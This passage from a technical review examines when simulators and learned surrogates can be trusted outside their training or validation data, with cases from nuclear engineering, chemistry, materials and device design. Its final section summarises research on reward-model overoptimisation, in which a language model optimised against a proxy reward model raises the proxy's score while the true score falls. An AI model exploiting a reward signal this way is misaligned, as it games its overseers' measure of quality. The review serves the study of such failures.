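Deciding which experiments to remove also depends heavily on judgement. Hiscox and colleagues had physical reasons to doubt the experiments they removed for the second design. The fuel was uranium oxide powder pressed in plastic bags, and the cans were slowly gaining weight. For the other designs, they mention only the size of the errors. The standard the NRC follows allows engineers to reject an outlier only if it conflicts with known physical behaviour, and the NRC considers it always wrong to remove results just to get a less restrictive limit. Hiscox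 and colleagues reported the results with and without the removed experiments, so readers can see the effect.

New experiments would help more than new statistics, but a critical experiment costs $425,000 to $2.1 million and takes 24 to 54 months, according to meeting notes published by the NRC. Hiscox and colleagues blamed their large errors partly on the shortage of experiments with intermediate enrichment. The handbook had 268 of these at the time, and LLNL counted 278 several years later. Hiscox and colleagues expect the difficulty to become more common as engineers design more unconventional reactors. That is a reason to think that inventive designs go beyond what the available tests cover, although four designs from one project can't show how common this is.

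### Rules in spaceflight and medicine

Other fields have no equivalent of c_k, because their rules must cover many kinds of simulator. NASA's standard for models and simulations requires analysts to record a model's limits of operation, but sets no percentage limit on extrapolation. If analysts go outside the recorded limits, they must warn decision-makers and give at least a qualitative estimate of the effect. Decision-makers may still accept the result.

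The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its V&V 40 standard (2018) for medical devices. Under it, engineers first state the exact question the model will help answer. They then rate how heavily the decision will rely on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. These two ratings determine how much evidence they need. They also judge how relevant the validation tests are to the intended use. A heart valve model validated with laboratory bench tests might be adequate for choosing which valve size to test next, but not for replacing a trial in patients.

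The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance builds on that standard. The agency asks device makers to explain how the validation conditions differ from the intended use, and to justify relying on the evidence despite those differences. The guidance covers physics-based models and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models.

These rules record the judgement of people who have seen many simulations succeed and fail. The NRC, for instance, wrote its advice in response to mistakes it had noticed in earlier validations, including badly chosen experiments and overlooked gaps. The rules are therefore good evidence of what experienced engineers worry about. But an evaluator cannot learn from them how often the simulator makes a large error on a design that satisfies the rules, or how often the rules reject a design that the simulator predicted correctly.

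Nuclear engineers could measure both rates with experiments they already have. They could treat each entry in the handbook as a new design, hide its measured k, predict the bias from the experiments that pass a given cut-off, and count the misses. The heavy-water solution is a single such trial, and the prediction was off by 1 per cent.

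## Applicability-domain methods tested on held-out molecules and materials

In many trials, chemists have hidden the measured properties of some molecules from a model and checked whether a rule can identify its unreliable predictions. Nuclear engineers could run the same kind of trial with their handbook. The chemists' models are trained on data, so the results are weak evidence about physics-based simulators. Some of the models of materials and devices below are surrogates, which researchers tested only against the simulators they approximate.

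A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a molecule's properties from its structure. Chemists describe each structure with numbers called descriptors, such as the molecule's weight or number of rings. They then fit a statistical model that relates these descriptors to a measured property, such as how strongly the molecule binds to a protein or how long it persists in soil.

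In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted five principles for using such models in chemical regulation. One is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", meaning a set of inputs for which it is considered reliable. Under this principle, the model's makers choose the rule that determines which inputs are in the set.

Adamczyk and Staniszewski (2026), in *Scikit-fingerprints*, describe a free library that makes 11 of these rules easy to apply. They write that a model's predictions are "trustworthy only for molecules resembling its training data". Held-out tests can check whether that is true and which kind of resemblance matters.

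### How the rules draw the boundary

The simplest rule rejects any molecule with a descriptor outside its range in the training data. This rule ignores unusual combinations of descriptors, the same weakness that let the thin bracket arm through. A convex hull catches some of these combinations, but it rejects almost every molecule when there are many descriptors.

Leverage takes account of how descriptors vary together. It comes from linear regression and measures how far a molecule lies from the average training molecule, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. For n training molecules and two standardised descriptors (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation r, a molecule with values a and b has the leverage

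h = 1/n + (a² + b² − 2rab) / (n(1 − r²)).

Suppose a chemist describes 100 training molecules by weight and surface area, which have a correlation of 0.9. A molecule at (1.5, 1.5), in standard deviations from the mean, is both heavier and larger than average, which fits the correlation. The bracket in the numerator of the leverage formula is 0.45, giving a leverage of 0.034. A molecule at (1.5, −1.5) is heavy but has a small surface, so its bracket is 8.55 and its leverage is 0.46. Chemists commonly set the cutoff at three times the average leverage of the training set. Here that is 3 × 3/100 = 0.09, since the regression has three coefficients. This rule accepts the first molecule and rejects the second. A range check would accept both, because 1.5 is an ordinary value for either descriptor.

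In a linear model, leverage (h) also gives the standard error of the fitted value, which is √h times the scatter of the measurements, or 0.18 times for the first molecule and 0.68 times for the second. This standard error covers only the uncertainty in the coefficients, so if the true relationship is curved, there is model-form error as well.

Leverage can also miss a gap in the training data. If 50 training molecules have a descriptor value of −1 and the other 50 have +1, a new molecule at 0 has a leverage of 0.01, half that of each training molecule, although the training set contains nothing like it.

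Nearest-neighbour rules would catch this molecule because they use the distance to the closest training examples rather than to the average. Chemists often measure that distance with fingerprints, which are long lists of zeros and ones recording which small arrangements of atoms a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If they share 30 features out of 60, their similarity is 0.5, and their distance, which is one minus the similarity, is also 0.5.

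In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) tested a rule based on distances between molecules. They calculate each training molecule's average distance to its three nearest neighbours, then take the mean and standard deviation of these averages. A new molecule is outside the domain if its own average is so high that, under a normal distribution, at most 5 per cent of training molecules would reach it. If the mean were 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.10, the cutoff would be about 0.56. A molecule whose three nearest neighbours lie at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 has an average of 0.60, so it would be outside. Because the cutoff is calculated from the training set, a more diverse set gets a higher cutoff.

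Kernel density estimation places a bump of probability on every training example and adds the bumps. A new case is outside the domain if the total at its position is too low. In the example with the hole, bumps with a standard deviation of 0.2 make the density at 0 about 130,000 times lower than at −1 or +1. The user chooses the width of the bumps, like the length-scale of a Gaussian process.

Another approach compares predictions from several models instead of measuring distance. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. If the predictions vary widely, the data do not determine the answer. Similar predictions are less informative, because all the trees may make the same error.

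### Random splits make the test too easy

The result of a held-out test depends heavily on how researchers choose the cases to hold out. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, shows this for microfluidic devices that make tiny droplets in narrow channels. Zhang used 868 rows of data to rebuild a published model that predicts droplet diameter from channel shape and flow properties. When Zhang held out rows at random, the average error was 5.3 per cent, but 99.5 per cent of the channel geometries in the test rows also appeared in the training rows. When Zhang put all the rows for each geometry in either the training set or the test set, the error rose to 11.7 per cent.

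The model's error bars had the same problem. Intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of measurements contained 91 per cent of the randomly held-out rows, but only 55 per cent of the 64 rows from four other publications.

A study of metal surfaces found that a model's accuracy fell much more for extreme values than for new materials. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on 58,332 surfaces to predict the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. Earlier researchers had calculated the work functions of these surfaces with density functional theory, a physics-based method.

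| Surfaces held out | Average error (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| Random surfaces | 0.10 |
| All surfaces of some materials | 0.12 |
| All surfaces below 2 or above 10 eV | 1.87 |

A forest predicts by averaging training values, so it can't predict a value higher than any in its training data. Designers who want a record-breaking material need accuracy in this third case. The other two tests are more common, but they don't detect the problem.

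Chemists often hold out whole families of similar molecules, or molecules measured after the training data. The second method is closest to how a company uses a model.

### Errors on either side of the boundary

In 2004 Robert Sheridan and colleagues at the drug company Merck reported that a molecule's similarity to the training set was a good guide to how accurate its prediction would be. In 2012 Sheridan separated good predictions from bad ones much better by also using the disagreement among the trees of a random forest and the predicted value itself. The predicted value helps because some ranges of activity are easier to predict than others. Later work suggested that similarity to the nearest neighbours is most useful when the training molecules are not very diverse.

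In 2012, Faizan Sahigara and colleagues applied several types of rules for defining the applicability domain to published models. The rules enclosed different regions, and the choice of threshold strongly affected which test molecules counted as extrapolation. Describing a molecule as "inside the applicability domain" therefore means little without the rule and threshold used.

A model that is less accurate on unfamiliar molecules can still be useful if its error bars widen to match. Hosni and colleagues tested whether the error bars become wrong outside the domain, and whether the nearest-neighbour rule can detect this.

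For numerical properties they used conformal prediction. The modeller sets aside part of the training data, measures the model's errors on it, and makes the prediction intervals just wide enough to contain a chosen share of the measurements, here 68 per cent. The intervals should contain the same share for new molecules from the same distribution, but the guarantee does not extend to molecules from a different distribution.

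In one example, involving molecules that act on the enzyme COX-2, the typical error was 26 per cent higher when the held-out molecules were a cluster of similar ones instead of a random sample. The model's prediction intervals widened by only 10 per cent, and the share of measurements inside them fell from 69 to 61 per cent, so the intervals reflected only part of the added uncertainty.

They then divided the test molecules with the nearest-neighbour rule. The table gives the share of cases in which results were worse outside the domain than inside, as the rule implies they should be. A case is one protein or toxicity test for the public data, or one time period for the data from Syngenta, an agricultural chemicals company. The ranges arise because Hosni and colleagues used several measures of performance and sometimes two test sets.

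| Data | Test molecules outside the domain | Predictions worse outside | Error estimates worse outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or inactive, 12 proteins | 57–96% | 67–83% | 25–92% |
| Toxic or not, 12 tests | 2–4% | 25–100% | 67–100% |
| Strength of effect, 21 proteins | 0–90% | 85–100% | 60–95% |
| Persistence in soil, 4 periods (Syngenta) | 15–39% | 0–75% | 75–100% |
| Solubility in fat against water, 4 periods (Syngenta) | 15–39% | 100% | 50–100% |

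Most of these differences point in the expected direction, but few are statistically significant after Hosni and colleagues correct for the many comparisons, and none is significant for toxicity or soil persistence. They attribute this mainly to small samples, since only 4 to 20 molecules fell outside the domain in each toxicity test, and they think the results that point the other way are due to chance. That is plausible for most of those results, but on one measure the error estimates were worse outside the domain for only 3 of 12 proteins, fewer than chance would give on average. Similarity seems to be a real but weak signal whose usefulness varies between datasets.

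The clearest success was with Syngenta's fat-solubility data. For molecules inside the domain, the intervals contained more than the intended 68 per cent of measurements in two of the four periods, and close to 68 per cent in another. The share never exceeded 68 per cent for molecules outside the domain.

For the 12 proteins in the first row, the rule rejected more than half of the newer molecules, and almost all of them in some cases. A chemist who followed it would discard most of the predictions the model was built to make. The rule had some basis, since across all the public data with yes-or-no outcomes, the model's accuracy beat chance in 76 per cent of runs inside the domain and 46 per cent outside it.

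### Conflicting results on materials

Schultz and colleagues published a general version of the kernel-density method in 2025. They fit the density to the descriptors of the training materials and score each new material by how improbable its descriptors are. They group held-out predictions by this score and calculate each group's error, then choose the cutoff that best separates groups with tolerable errors from the rest. They found that high scores were associated with larger errors and less reliable error estimates across several model types and material properties. Materials that chemists consider unrelated to the training set also received high scores.

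There is no natural cutoff, so users have to decide what error they can tolerate. Meng and colleagues wanted only very reliable work functions, so they set their cutoff where the typical error reached about half the spread of work functions in the data. With that cutoff, 84 per cent of the data were reliable and accepted, 9.4 per cent were unreliable and rejected, and only 0.64 per cent were unreliable but accepted. (The correct decisions add up to 93.4 per cent, although the paper states 95.4.) These figures are impressive, but they are based on typical errors for groups of surfaces. They show that predictions are worse on average for surfaces far from the training data, but not that the rule can pick out individual bad predictions.

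The rule also rejected every surface in the training data with a work function above 7 electronvolts. Meng and colleagues were searching for surfaces with extreme work functions, so the rule was strictest where the most valuable discoveries might lie. It still accepted about 95 per cent of the 11 million candidate surfaces. Among the accepted candidates, the highest work function confirmed by density functional theory was 7.00 electronvolts. Nobody ran that calculation on the roughly half a million rejected surfaces, so the number of good materials the rule excluded is unknown.

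A larger test, published in November 2026, gave a far worse result. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 methods of out-of-distribution detection, which flag inputs that differ from a model's training data. The models were graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. For each test, Yu and colleagues trained a network without one category of material, such as carbides or cubic crystals, then measured how well each detector distinguished materials in that category from ordinary held-out ones. The tests covered 264 usable combinations of five properties, four kinds of network and 15 ways of dividing the materials.

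Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random material from the missing category as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.531, and kernel density estimation averaged 0.518.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the correct answers, which no real user would have. In some combinations it separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the detectors had missed information that was present. But for three of the five properties, even this classifier did no better than guessing. All the detectors used the network's internal representation of each material, not the material's composition. A network trained to predict stiffness under pressure may keep only broad features, such as density and bond strength, and discard the details that identify a carbide.

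This partly explains the conflict with Schultz and colleagues, who measured distance in descriptors researchers had chosen for their physical relevance. Meng and colleagues used 15 of them, including how strongly the surface atoms attract electrons. A distance reflects only the features used to calculate it, and Yu and colleagues did not run their detectors directly on composition or structure.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a detector recognises a new category, while Schultz and colleagues tested whether it predicts error. The network was less accurate on the new category in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, it was at least as accurate, so a detector that flagged the new category would have correctly identified it as new but wrongly suggested that the predictions were less reliable. Among the 153, the best detector scored higher where the loss of accuracy was greater,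 by about 0.18 for each doubling of the error ratio, although this trend explained less than half of the variation.

Yu and colleagues also discarded the predictions that each detector rated as most unusual. This removed large errors somewhat more often than discarding at random, and achieved 14 to 37 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

### Distance is not error

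Distance rules can fail by accepting inaccurate predictions close to the training data or by rejecting accurate ones far from it. Zhang's study contains a clear example of the first failure. Zhang trained a model on droplets made with several surfactants, the soap-like chemicals that stabilise droplets, and recorded its predictions for 87 droplets made with another surfactant before looking at the measurements. All 87 passed the range check. The average error was 19.8 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent when Zhang had left out each of the other surfactants in turn. The model's 90 per cent intervals contained only 45 per cent of the measurements.

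The new surfactant had changed how droplet size depended on the recorded inputs, so familiar inputs now led to different results. Zhang had fixed four rules in advance, including nearest-neighbour distance, and none gave a benefit that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A rule based only on the inputs cannot detect such a change unless it also happens to show up in the inputs.

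A study of a chemical plant shows the opposite failure. In *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained 12 surrogates on 2,730 runs of a physics-based simulator of methyl acetate production. The inputs were five operating conditions, such as temperature and pressure. The team tested the surrogates on 946 new runs within the training ranges and on 345 runs in which at least one condition was 20 per cent or more beyond its training range. The table shows the average error in the predicted yield.

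| Surrogate | Inside the ranges | Outside the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| Second-best neural network | 3.7% | 14.9% |
| CatBoost (tree-based) | 12.2% | 44.7% |
| Random forest | 16.5% | 52.2% |
| Linear regression | 44.2% | 115.0% |

Every surrogate was tested on the same 345 runs, at the same distance from the same training data, yet the errors ranged from 7 to 115 per cent. The best network was more accurate outside the training ranges than the random forest was inside them. Distance correctly indicated that each surrogate would become less accurate, but not whether it would still be accurate enough. Beyond the last training value, a decision tree repeats its final prediction, whereas a network continues the trend in some form.

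Trinh and colleagues chose the best network partly for its accuracy on these same runs, so 7 per cent is probably optimistic. The simulator is also noise-free, and they report no abrupt change in the physics just beyond the ranges.

Continuing a trend beyond the training data can also fail. Verrinder and Markham (2026), in *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, trained a neural network on simulated semiconductor laser designs with 12 parameters. One parameter was the thickness of the waveguide, the layer that confines the light, which went up to 500 nanometres in the training data. They took one good design and increased this thickness to 1,000 nanometres. As soon as the thickness passed 500 nanometres, the network predicted that the internal loss, the light absorbed or scattered inside the laser, would change in the wrong direction. This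 was a single sweep of one parameter, and the network's predictions might have been better for others.

Both studies used neural networks as surrogates for physics-based simulators and applied them outside the range of their training data. One network remained usable, but the other got the sign of a trend wrong. An evaluator could not have predicted this difference from the type of model or from how far outside that range it was applied.

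Even when distance and error are correlated, the reason may not be the one the rule assumes. Zhang applied a nearest-neighbour rule to the 64 droplet measurements from other publications. Over the whole set, 59 per cent of predictions were within 10 micrometres of the measurement, compared with 92 per cent of the 26 that the rule accepted. That looks like a strong success, even though the rule rejected 14 good predictions.

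But the rule accepted every measurement from two of the publications and none from the other two, so it was detecting unfamiliar laboratories rather than unreliable designs. The correlation between distance and relative error was 0.79 within one publication and negative within two others.

Zhang then ranked the 64 predictions by various scores, discarded the most suspect first, and averaged the relative error of the remaining predictions over all possible stopping points. A lower average is better.

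| Score used for ranking | Average remaining error |
|---|---|
| Width of the channel (hydraulic diameter) | 7.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 10.5% |
| Random order | 10.9% |
| Disagreement among models | 12.7% |

Channel size predicted error better than any of the distance rules, and disagreement among models predicted it worse than chance. Four sources are too few to tell whether the first result has a physical cause or comes from the sources themselves. Still, that result supports the earlier argument that engineers should measure position in the few variables that govern the error.

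Supporters of distance rules can argue that an imperfect warning is still useful, because a false alarm leads to one extra simulation or measurement, while a missed error may lead to a failed product. The evidence from fat solubility and work functions shows that a rule can work well for a particular model and dataset, but not that it will work for others. Before adopting a rule that worked elsewhere, an evaluator would have to test it on held-out cases that differ from the training data in the same way as the new designs will.

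### How many new measurements restore accuracy

Measuring a few of the new cases shows the model's error directly and can help correct it. Zhang estimated how many measurements this takes, using six public data tables on droplets and on liposomes and similar fatty particles. In each of 107 trials, Zhang hid one group of rows, such as all those from one device or laboratory, and trained a model on the rest of the table. Zhang then revealed some measurements from the hidden group and used them to fit a correction for the model's errors. Zhang counted the corrected model as usable once its error on the remaining hidden rows fell to 1.25 times the cross-validation error its developer would have reported.

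| What was new | Trials in which 20 measurements or fewer were enough |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 94% |
| Laboratory | 90% |
| Device | 40% |

The figure for chemistry falls to 27 per cent if the study's rule on measurement noise is read more strictly, so it is much less reliable than it looks. New devices were the hardest to correct for, which fits the general difficulty of extrapolating to new shapes. No method of choosing the first measurements from the inputs alone passed the control tests, in which Zhang shuffled the results.

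Twenty measurements are affordable for droplets, but twenty nuclear critical experiments would cost $8.5 million at the lowest quoted price. The trials also used groups that already existed in published tables, so they show how quickly a model adapts to another laboratory's ordinary work. A search might choose designs much further away, but it could also avoid those regions if its designer builds an applicability domain into it.

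### Held-out cases that no optimiser chose

In almost all of these tests, researchers chose the held-out cases at random or by date, chemical family or laboratory, whereas an optimiser chooses candidates for their high predicted scores. A rule that lets through one large error in 150 cases may therefore be excellent for ordinary molecules but much less reassuring for a search through a million candidates.

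In the laser study, Verrinder and Markham used their surrogate to score a million designs, all within the training ranges. They kept the 37 with the best combinations of low threshold current (the current at which the laser starts to work) and low internal loss, then ran the full simulator on them.

| Predicted quantity | Average error, 750 held-out designs | Average error, 37 selected designs |
|---|---|---|
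| Threshold current (minimised) | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Internal loss (minimised) | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Peak efficiency | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Temperature rise | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The errors in the two minimised quantities nearly doubled, although every design would have passed a range check. Predictions of internal loss were on average 3.1 per cent too low, so almost all of the error made the designs look better. The predicted threshold current for one design was wrong by 26.5 per cent.

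Verrinder and Markham suggest that the selected designs probably lie near the edges of the training ranges, where there are fewer examples. That may partly explain the errors, but it doesn't easily explain why the temperature predictions hardly got worse. If the search favoured designs that looked good because of prediction errors, that would explain both the direction of the errors and why predictions of the two minimised quantities worsened most. With 37 designs from one search, the two causes can't be separated.

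The damage was modest in this case, and other searches also ended with fairly accurate predictions. Trinh and colleagues report that their surrogate's yield was within 3 per cent of the simulator's in the optimised region, and its energy cost within 10 per cent. Meng and colleagues ran density functional theory on about 1,500 surfaces that the forest had predicted to be extreme and the density rule had accepted. About 80 per cent of the results agreed with the predictions within the error bars. Bars one standard deviation wide would be expected to cover 68 per cent, but these also allowed for error in the calculation itself. The forest tended to overestimate high work functions but showed no such bias for low ones. Without the same calculations for rejected surfaces, the study cannot show how much of this accuracy was due to the density rule.

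## Experiments that vary how hard a design is optimised

In the laser study, Verrinder and Markham compared designs that a search had selected with designs it had not selected. They studied only one search, and a more aggressive one might have found larger errors. To test this, researchers have to raise the optimisation pressure in stages and measure the true scores of designs at each stage. This is expensive because it means measuring many designs that nobody intends to use.

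### Proteins with measured brightness

Fannjiang and colleagues avoided the expense of new measurements by choosing a problem for which another team had already measured every possible design. Two parent fluorescent proteins differ at 13 positions. Taking the amino acid from one parent or the other at each position gives 2¹³, or 8,192, variants, and the earlier team had measured how brightly each one glows in red and in blue.

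Fannjiang and colleagues picked 96, 192 or 384 variants at random and fitted a regression model to their brightness. They then drew a new variant with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), the same reweighting as in the bracket example. At λ = 0, every variant is equally likely to be drawn. At λ = 6, a variant is about 400 times as likely to be drawn as one whose predicted brightness is one unit lower. They ran 2,000 trials at each of four optimisation pressures (λ = 0, 2, 4 and 6).

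They also wanted an interval around each prediction that would contain the measured brightness at least 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee this when the model itself has helped to choose the protein. With 96 measured variants, their version works as follows:

1. Choose a possible brightness for the new protein, such as 1.2, and add the protein to the data as if someone had measured that value.
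2. Leave out each of the 97 proteins in turn, fit the model to the other 96, and record how far it misses the one left out.
3. Give each miss a weight, which is the probability that the design procedure would propose that protein, using the model just fitted, divided by its probability under random sampling.
4. Find the smallest miss for which all misses up to that size carry at least 90 per cent of the total weight. Keep the value 1.2 if the new protein's own miss is no larger.
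5. Repeat this for every value from 0 to 2.2 in steps of 0.02. The values kept form the interval.

The weights correct for the procedure's preference for proteins with high predictions, but they also limit what the method can conclude under high optimisation pressure. If the new protein carries more than 10 per cent of the total weight, the other 96 together carry less than 90 per cent, so every value passes and the interval covers the whole grid. This happens once the new protein's weight exceeds about 11 times the average weight of the others. With 384 measured variants, the threshold is about 43 times.

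Harder optimisation produced brighter proteins. Most variants have a blue brightness below 0.5, but at λ = 4 and above, many designs measured around 1.5, close to the maximum of 1.6. The intervals contained the measured value about as often as intended, never more than 92.4 per cent of the time. They widened as λ rose. At λ = 4 with 96 training variants, and at λ = 6 with 96 or 192, many covered the entire range of brightness, so the model gave almost no information about designs that were often good.

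The red data gave a worse trade-off. Predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but the intervals widened much faster than for blue. Fannjiang and colleagues counted how often the whole interval was above the brightness of one of the parent proteins. For blue, this happened more often as λ grew, but for red it happened less often once λ went above 2, and an engineer looking only at predicted brightness would have had no reason to stop there.

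In a second experiment, they designed variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They had data on how well about 8.5 million variants package their genetic cargo, and trained a neural network on most of it. The designs' true average again improved as λ rose from 1 to 7. The intervals hardly widened up to λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17 per cent of the designs had infinitely wide intervals.

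This experiment also gives a rough measure of how far the designs had moved. To find designs with known results, the researchers filtered 990,000 held-out variants so that those remaining followed the design distribution. Several thousand remained at λ = 1, but at λ = 7 sometimes fewer than ten did. The filter is strict because the rarest and most favoured variants determine how many others it must discard. Even so, almost none of this large random sample could represent the most strongly optimised designs.

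Both experiments stayed within the family of proteins that the training data came from. This matters because the guarantee holds only if random sampling has some chance of producing every protein that the design procedure might propose. Similarly, if a firm tests only aluminium brackets, no weighting of the results can make them apply to plastic ones.

### A dispute over molecule generators

Chemists use search programs to invent molecules that a model predicts will be active against a disease-related protein. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, reported that such searches can go wrong in ways that standard performance measures miss. The main experiment in the later dispute used three public datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active.

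In one experiment, each dataset was split in half at random, and a random forest trained on one half guided a search for molecules. The forest's score for a molecule is the share of its decision trees that classify it as active. Two control forests were also trained but never used in the search, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. As the search continued, the guiding forest's score climbed, while the control scores levelled off far below it and sometimes fell.

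Optimisation pressure here is the number of search rounds. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the control forests' scores stood in for measurements. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had found features that happened to raise the guiding forest's score but not the other forests' scores.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, proposed another explanation. Two forests can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about the few molecules that one of them scores highest. In that case, any method that picks high scorers would show a gap between the two forests' scores, even if it picked from the original data.

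To distinguish between the two interpretations, they kept 10 per cent of the molecules out of every forest's training data. They then compared the control scores of the generated molecules with those of held-out molecules that had the same guiding scores. The generated molecules should have lower control scores if the search exploits the guiding forest, and similar ones if the forests simply score molecules differently.

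The forests' scores differed greatly before any search began. In the dataset for the protein EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest guiding scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the forest trained on the other half. Langevin and colleagues used such comparisons to calculate, for each round, the range in which 95 per cent of control scores should fall if the search added no error of its own. The observed control scores never dropped below that range.

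They also built two tasks in which the forests agreed on held-out molecules. When they ran the same three search programs on these tasks, the gap almost disappeared.

An engineer could apply the same test to a simulator by comparing optimised and ordinary designs with the same predicted score. Any additional error in the optimised designs would then come from the search. However, this study's evidence is weaker than its method. The held-out sets were ten per cent of each dataset, only 67 to 84 molecules, and few of these scored highly, so Langevin and colleagues added artificial variants to make the sets about ten times larger. For EGFR, no held-out molecule had a guiding score much above 0.6. They acknowledge that the searches may still have exploited the guiding forest. In the two new tasks, they also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a general chemical database,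 which may account for some of the improvement.

Neither side established how far the searches had moved from the data. They compared the generated molecules' similarity to the two halves of the dataset, but a molecule can be closer to one half than the other and still be far from both. The generated molecules were more similar to the half that trained the guiding forest, and in two of the three datasets, so were high-scoring held-out molecules.

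Signs of such movement appeared even in the tasks where the forests agreed. Some generated molecules had long chains of sulphur atoms or repeated nitrogen-rich rings, which medicinal chemists would not want in a drug. Agreement between the forests therefore doesn't show that a molecule is sound, because forests trained on similar data can all lack the examples needed to judge it.

### When only the surrogate reports success

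Engineers who optimise a design against a surrogate can usually check the result with the slower simulator. Sometimes the surrogate predicts that the design meets its target almost exactly, but the full electromagnetic solver shows that it misses by a wide margin, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out designs. Song, Wang and colleagues named this the "optimization illusion" in *HFORD* (June 2026).

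They design inductors and transformers, tiny metal coils on chips for high-frequency radio. An important property of a coil is its quality factor, which varies with frequency and is higher when the coil wastes less energy. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated quality-factor curves have similar shapes, but their peaks are far enough apart that the design misses its target. They attribute this mismatch to searches that leave the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance, where random sampling produces few examples.

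The definition treats the electromagnetic solver's output as correct, so it covers the surrogate's error but not the solver's. Song and colleagues describe the problem clearly, but their inductor example compares four design methods on the same target instead of optimising progressively harder with one, so it cannot show how quickly the problem worsens as a search becomes stronger.

In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), searches for better power-electronics modules exploited surrogate errors at the edges of the design space. Among the test designs, the three largest errors in predicted ceramic stress were for thin ceramic with thick copper on both faces, a combination with only one training example. The errors were measured against a finite-element model, and changing that model's grid changed the stress in some designs by up to 16 per cent,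 so the evidence is only indicative.

*Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) also found that its surrogate disagreed most with a physics-based simulator near or beyond the edges of the training data. In one of the three worst cases, the search had also settled on a different local optimum. A disappointing design can therefore result from the search as well as from the surrogate's errors.

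The effect of relying on a surrogate also depends on the design target. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared a search guided only by a surrogate with one in which the full solver scored every candidate. The surrogate-only search did significantly worse on designs meant to block a band of frequencies, but about equally well on designs meant to let a band through. The suggested reason is that designs of the second kind are more common, so the search could find them without leaving the training data. This is inferred from the results, not from measured distances to the training data.

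Limits on individual parameters can still let a search move far from the training wings. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents search for better wings, lets each of 38 standardised parameters range from −3.5 to 3.5. If the parameters were independent, a typical training wing would lie about 6 standard deviations from the average wing, and a wing with every parameter at its limit would lie about 22 away. The errors of the benchmark's surrogate vary most away from the training wings, and optimisation pushes designs in that direction.

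### A stronger search that found better designs

A more powerful search does not always produce worse results. *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues, 2022) compared two search methods on the same learned simulator and scored the final designs with the solver that had generated the simulator's training data.

The cross-entropy method samples 20 to 40 designs at each step and moves towards the best ones. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters together. It needs far fewer simulations than the cross-entropy method, especially when a design has hundreds of parameters.

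In one group of tasks, the designer shapes or rotates obstacles to guide falling water to a target. The simulator's training data contained only one to four straight obstacles, while the designs included curved cups with many joints, and grids of 36 rotating pieces. Allen and colleagues describe these designs as far outside the training data. They base this on the obvious difference in shape and do not give a numerical distance.

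Gradient descent beat sampling on the same learned simulator by 16 to 119 per cent on average, depending on the task. It also beat sampling on the solver by 4 to 38 per cent, even though the solver also scored the designs. Sampling often stopped improving early, while the true scores of the gradient designs kept rising. On these problems, the weakness of the sampling search lowered scores more than the errors of the learned simulator did.

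Allen and colleagues think the simulator worked on new shapes because it had learned how water particles collide with nearby surfaces, and those local rules also hold for a curved cup. This fits the earlier argument that a new design may create only familiar local conditions. Simulating longer periods improved the designs up to about 225 time steps, after which they started to get worse, probably because small errors accumulated.

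The solver also made errors, so a disagreement between it and the learned simulator does not always mean the learned simulator is wrong. In designs with many joints, the solver's particles sometimes got stuck between the pieces. This fault was absent from the simpler training data, so the learned simulator did not reproduce it. Allen and colleagues think the learned simulator may be closer to reality in these cases, but nobody built the designs, so this remains untested.

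### Score curves from language models

The best-known measurements of optimisation pressure come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like a piece of text. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and tracked its scores from both the small models and the large one.

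The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. They described the true gain in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones:

- for picking the best of n outputs, gain = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 outputs. At d = 5 the gain has fallen to zero.

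They measured distance directly, which the engineering studies rarely do. But reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same distance did not mean the same degree of over-optimisation for both methods.

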